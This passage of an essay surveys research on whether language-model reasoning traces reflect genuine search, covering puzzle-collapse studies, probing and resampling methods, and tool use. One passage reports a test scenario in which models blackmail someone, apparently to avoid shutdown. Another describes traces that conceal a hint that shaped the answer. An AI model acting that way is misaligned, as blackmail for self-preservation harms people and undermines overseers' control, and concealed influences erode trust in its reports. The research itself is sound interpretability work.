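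On small puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on medium ones, but beyond a certain size (around eight disks in the Tower of Hanoi), both types scored close to zero. Near that size, the reasoning models also wrote shorter traces, although most were far below their length limit. Giving the models the solution algorithm in the prompt didn't help.

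The researchers also checked the candidate solutions in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces. On easy puzzles, a correct solution often appeared early, followed by wrong ones. On medium puzzles, wrong solutions came first and correct ones later, and on the hardest puzzles, no correct solution appeared. A search that discards failures would produce the pattern seen on medium puzzles. However, the simulator only shows which candidates were wrong, not why the model moved on from them.

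In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) objected that some of the failures were artefacts of the test. At ten tokens per move, listing the moves for 15 disks takes about 328,000 tokens, but the limit was 64,000. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, yet the original study scored these cases as failures. When Lawsen asked for a program that would print the moves for 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one, though he ran only a few trials. The models could have recalled such a program, since the algorithm is well known.

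Shojaee and colleagues removed the unsolvable River Crossing puzzles and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks, but they maintained that the models' accuracy collapses on harder puzzles. Hanoi with eight disks requires 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens, and the models typically made their first mistake around move 40. Some models also failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

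A model's success rate can collapse on longer puzzles even if its accuracy on each move stays the same. A model that gets each move right 99 per cent of the time would complete 31 moves in 73 per cent of attempts, 127 moves in 28 per cent and 255 moves in 8 per cent. Shojaee and colleagues tested whether random sampling caused such errors by making DeepSeek-R1 always choose its most probable token. Its performance still collapsed, so random sampling wasn't the main cause, but a model can also make mistakes about the disks' positions without any randomness. In an example from *BeyondBench* (2025), a small model made 22 correct moves with seven disks, placed a disk on a smaller one, and declared the puzzle solved at move 63 of the 127 required. *LEAD* (2026) argues that failures on long puzzles often come from errors in carrying out a plan, not from an inability to make one.

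Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested both sides' claims with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few Hanoi moves at a time to keep each answer short, and the model still failed from about eight disks, so the length limit can't be the full explanation. When they used only solvable River Crossing puzzles, the model reliably solved those with 100 pairs and a boat that holds four people, but it struggled with five pairs and a boat that holds three.

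The 100-pair puzzle requires no search, because one pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others across one pair at a time, in 197 crossings. The Tower of Hanoi also has a standard procedure that determines every move, so a long solution mainly tests whether a model can follow it accurately. So the collapse on the Tower of Hanoi and the success with 100 pairs are both weak evidence about whether models compare options. The five-pair puzzle is a better test of search because it has few solutions and no similarly simple rule, and the model did poorly on it.

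### Do the written steps produce the answer?

One approach is to find out how early the answer is available. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) did this for DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS in *Reasoning Theater*. They trained probes to predict the final answer from the activations for the trace so far, and also interrupted the models and made them answer. A separate language model read each unfinished trace and judged whether the text had reached an answer.

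On questions that mostly require recall, the probes and forced answers were accurate almost from the start, long before the reader could find an answer in the text. On graduate-level science questions, the probes, forced answers and reader all improved gradually. The difference between how quickly the probe and the reader gained accuracy was 0.417 for DeepSeek-R1 on the easier questions and 0.012 on the harder ones, so the model seems to need much of its written reasoning only on the harder questions. The contrast was weaker for GPT-OSS, at 0.435 and 0.227. Stopping as soon as the probe was confident saved up to 80 per cent of tokens on the easier questions and 30 per cent on the harder ones, with similar accuracy.

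Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found that models often settle on an answer within a single reasoning step, after which the remaining steps don't change the answer's probability. Cutting the written reasoning off at that step shortened it by up to 55 per cent. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) also tracks the predicted answer through the written reasoning and suggests that many tokens may have no direct influence on the answer.

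An answer that a probe can read early may still change. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports that models asked directly for their answer usually settled on the correct one only near the end of the trace. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) adds that a probe may be detecting the words the model is about to write instead of its final answer. In *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), models could give the correct answer after the first step in under 5 per cent of the trials they eventually got right. How early an answer appears evidently depends on the task.

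Changing the trace gives more direct evidence. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, slightly altered the numbers in a step and measured the change in *p*, the probability of the original answer. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with those steps altered too. A step's score is the average size of the two changes:

½ ( |*p*(intact step) − *p*(altered step)|, earlier steps intact + |*p*(intact step) − *p*(altered step)|, earlier steps altered )

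For example, suppose altering a step lowers *p* from 0.90 to 0.88 when the earlier steps are intact, and from 0.30 to 0.10 when they aren't. The score is ½(0.02 + 0.20) = 0.11. The step matters, but keeping the earlier steps intact masks most of its effect.

On a set of mathematics problems, over 30 per cent of the steps written by Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 60 per cent of those written by Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.005 or less. Another large model kept most of its accuracy when the lowest-scoring half of its steps were deleted, but quickly lost accuracy when high-scoring steps were deleted, so some written steps do contribute to the answer. Some of the low-scoring steps, which Zhao and colleagues call decorative, may be backups. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) found that changing or deleting one step seldom matters, because the model can recover the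 answer from the others.

*The Last Word Often Wins* found that models given a finished trace tend to copy an answer stated in it, even though they work towards the answer step by step when they write the trace themselves. An altered calculation may then seem irrelevant only because the model can still copy the old answer.

Resampling avoids this by deleting everything from a chosen sentence onwards and letting the model continue many times. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, did this 100 times for each sentence in 20 traces by a 14-billion-weight model. They compared the answers that followed the original sentence with those that followed a sentence with a different meaning. Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt, including those that backtracked, changed the answers more than calculations did. When they instead made the model answer immediately after each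 sentence, calculations had the largest effect. Both results make sense if a plan determines which calculations come later. The sample is small, but a search would depend on sentences like lines 2 and 3 of the block trace.

When a sentence is deleted from a reasoning trace, the model often writes the same idea again later, which can make an important sentence seem to have no effect. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, therefore resampled until the idea stayed out of the rest of the trace. They studied a test scenario in which models blackmail someone, apparently to avoid being shut down. Sentences about the model's own survival disappeared after about one to four resamplings, and removing them hardly changed how often the model chose blackmail. Sentences that planned the blackmail had more effect. The talk of survival therefore looks more like a justification than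 a cause.

Macar and colleagues also tried to reduce blackmail by inserting sentences into the model's reasoning. Handwritten sentences had almost no effect. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model itself had generated at that point worked much better, in some cases eliminating the blackmail. So when a handwritten edit fails to change an answer, the answer may still depend on the written reasoning.

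In another experiment, a model received questions with a hint, such as a professor's opinion, that favoured a wrong answer. The researchers chose reasoning traces that led to the wrong answer without mentioning the hint and copied their opening sentences into a prompt without the hint. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The written reasoning therefore influenced the answer, even though it omitted the hint that had shaped it.

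A reasoning trace can be a real search, a partial record or an account given afterwards, and a single trace may combine all three. It is a search to the extent that later choices depend on the written options and their predicted results. It is a partial record because each pass through the model computes things that don't appear in the text, such as a word prepared in advance or, as in the chess network, a solution that later layers override. It is an account given afterwards if the answer was already settled, because later steps can then only explain or check it.

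For the block problem, a researcher could replace line 2 with the false claim that moving A onto C leads to a four-action plan, delete everything after it, and resample. If the model then chose that plan, the written evaluation would have influenced its choice. If the model corrected the mistake, this would be evidence that it predicts consequences instead of relying on the text.

### More text and more time

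Reasoning models do much better on hard problems when they can write before answering, so they seem to pass the extra-time test easily. But extra text can help even if the model isn't comparing plans. For example, the model can write down each carry when adding long numbers, check its work, or follow a fixed recipe with too many steps for one pass.

A model that writes more text can also make more attempts at a problem. Shojaee and colleagues gave ordinary and reasoning models the same total number of tokens on a set of mathematics problems and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. The ordinary models, which made more and shorter attempts, did about as well as the reasoning models. The reasoning models still did better on medium-sized puzzles, so extra attempts don't explain all of the benefit.

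Even text without any reasoning can help. *Think Fast* (2026) repeated the question in the prompt for models that had to answer immediately. This raised Claude Opus 4.6's score by 20 to 28 percentage points on one benchmark and lowered it by 16 to 19 on another, depending on the number of repetitions. The repetitions added no new information or written options, but they gave the model more positions at which to compute.

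The length of a trace is also a poor measure of search. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* found that the number of tokens o1-preview used on Blocksworld didn't correspond to how many positions a search program would have to examine. The extra-time test would be more informative if it kept the length of the text constant and varied whether the text contains alternatives and their predicted results.

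### Where the system ends

Many models can also write and run programs. Suppose one receives the block problem, translates it into a formal language and sends it to a conventional planner, which returns the six actions. The planner has searched, and the combination of model and planner has deliberated, but the model may only have recognised which program to use. If the model writes the search program itself, it has a method for finding plans, but the comparisons still happen when the program runs.

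Shojaee and colleagues barred tools for this reason, comparing their use to using software in an exam on solving integrals by hand. Corrêa and colleagues also allowed no tools. These restrictions suit a test of what the model can do with text alone, but the results can underestimate what it can do when people use it with tools.

Even without tools, the network relies on a program that picks each token and runs the network again, so a search across the text should be attributed to the network, that program and the text together. Researchers need to specify which of these they are testing. They can then change one part at a time. If the model uses an external planner, for example, they can make the planner return a flawed plan and see whether the model detects the flaw before acting on it.
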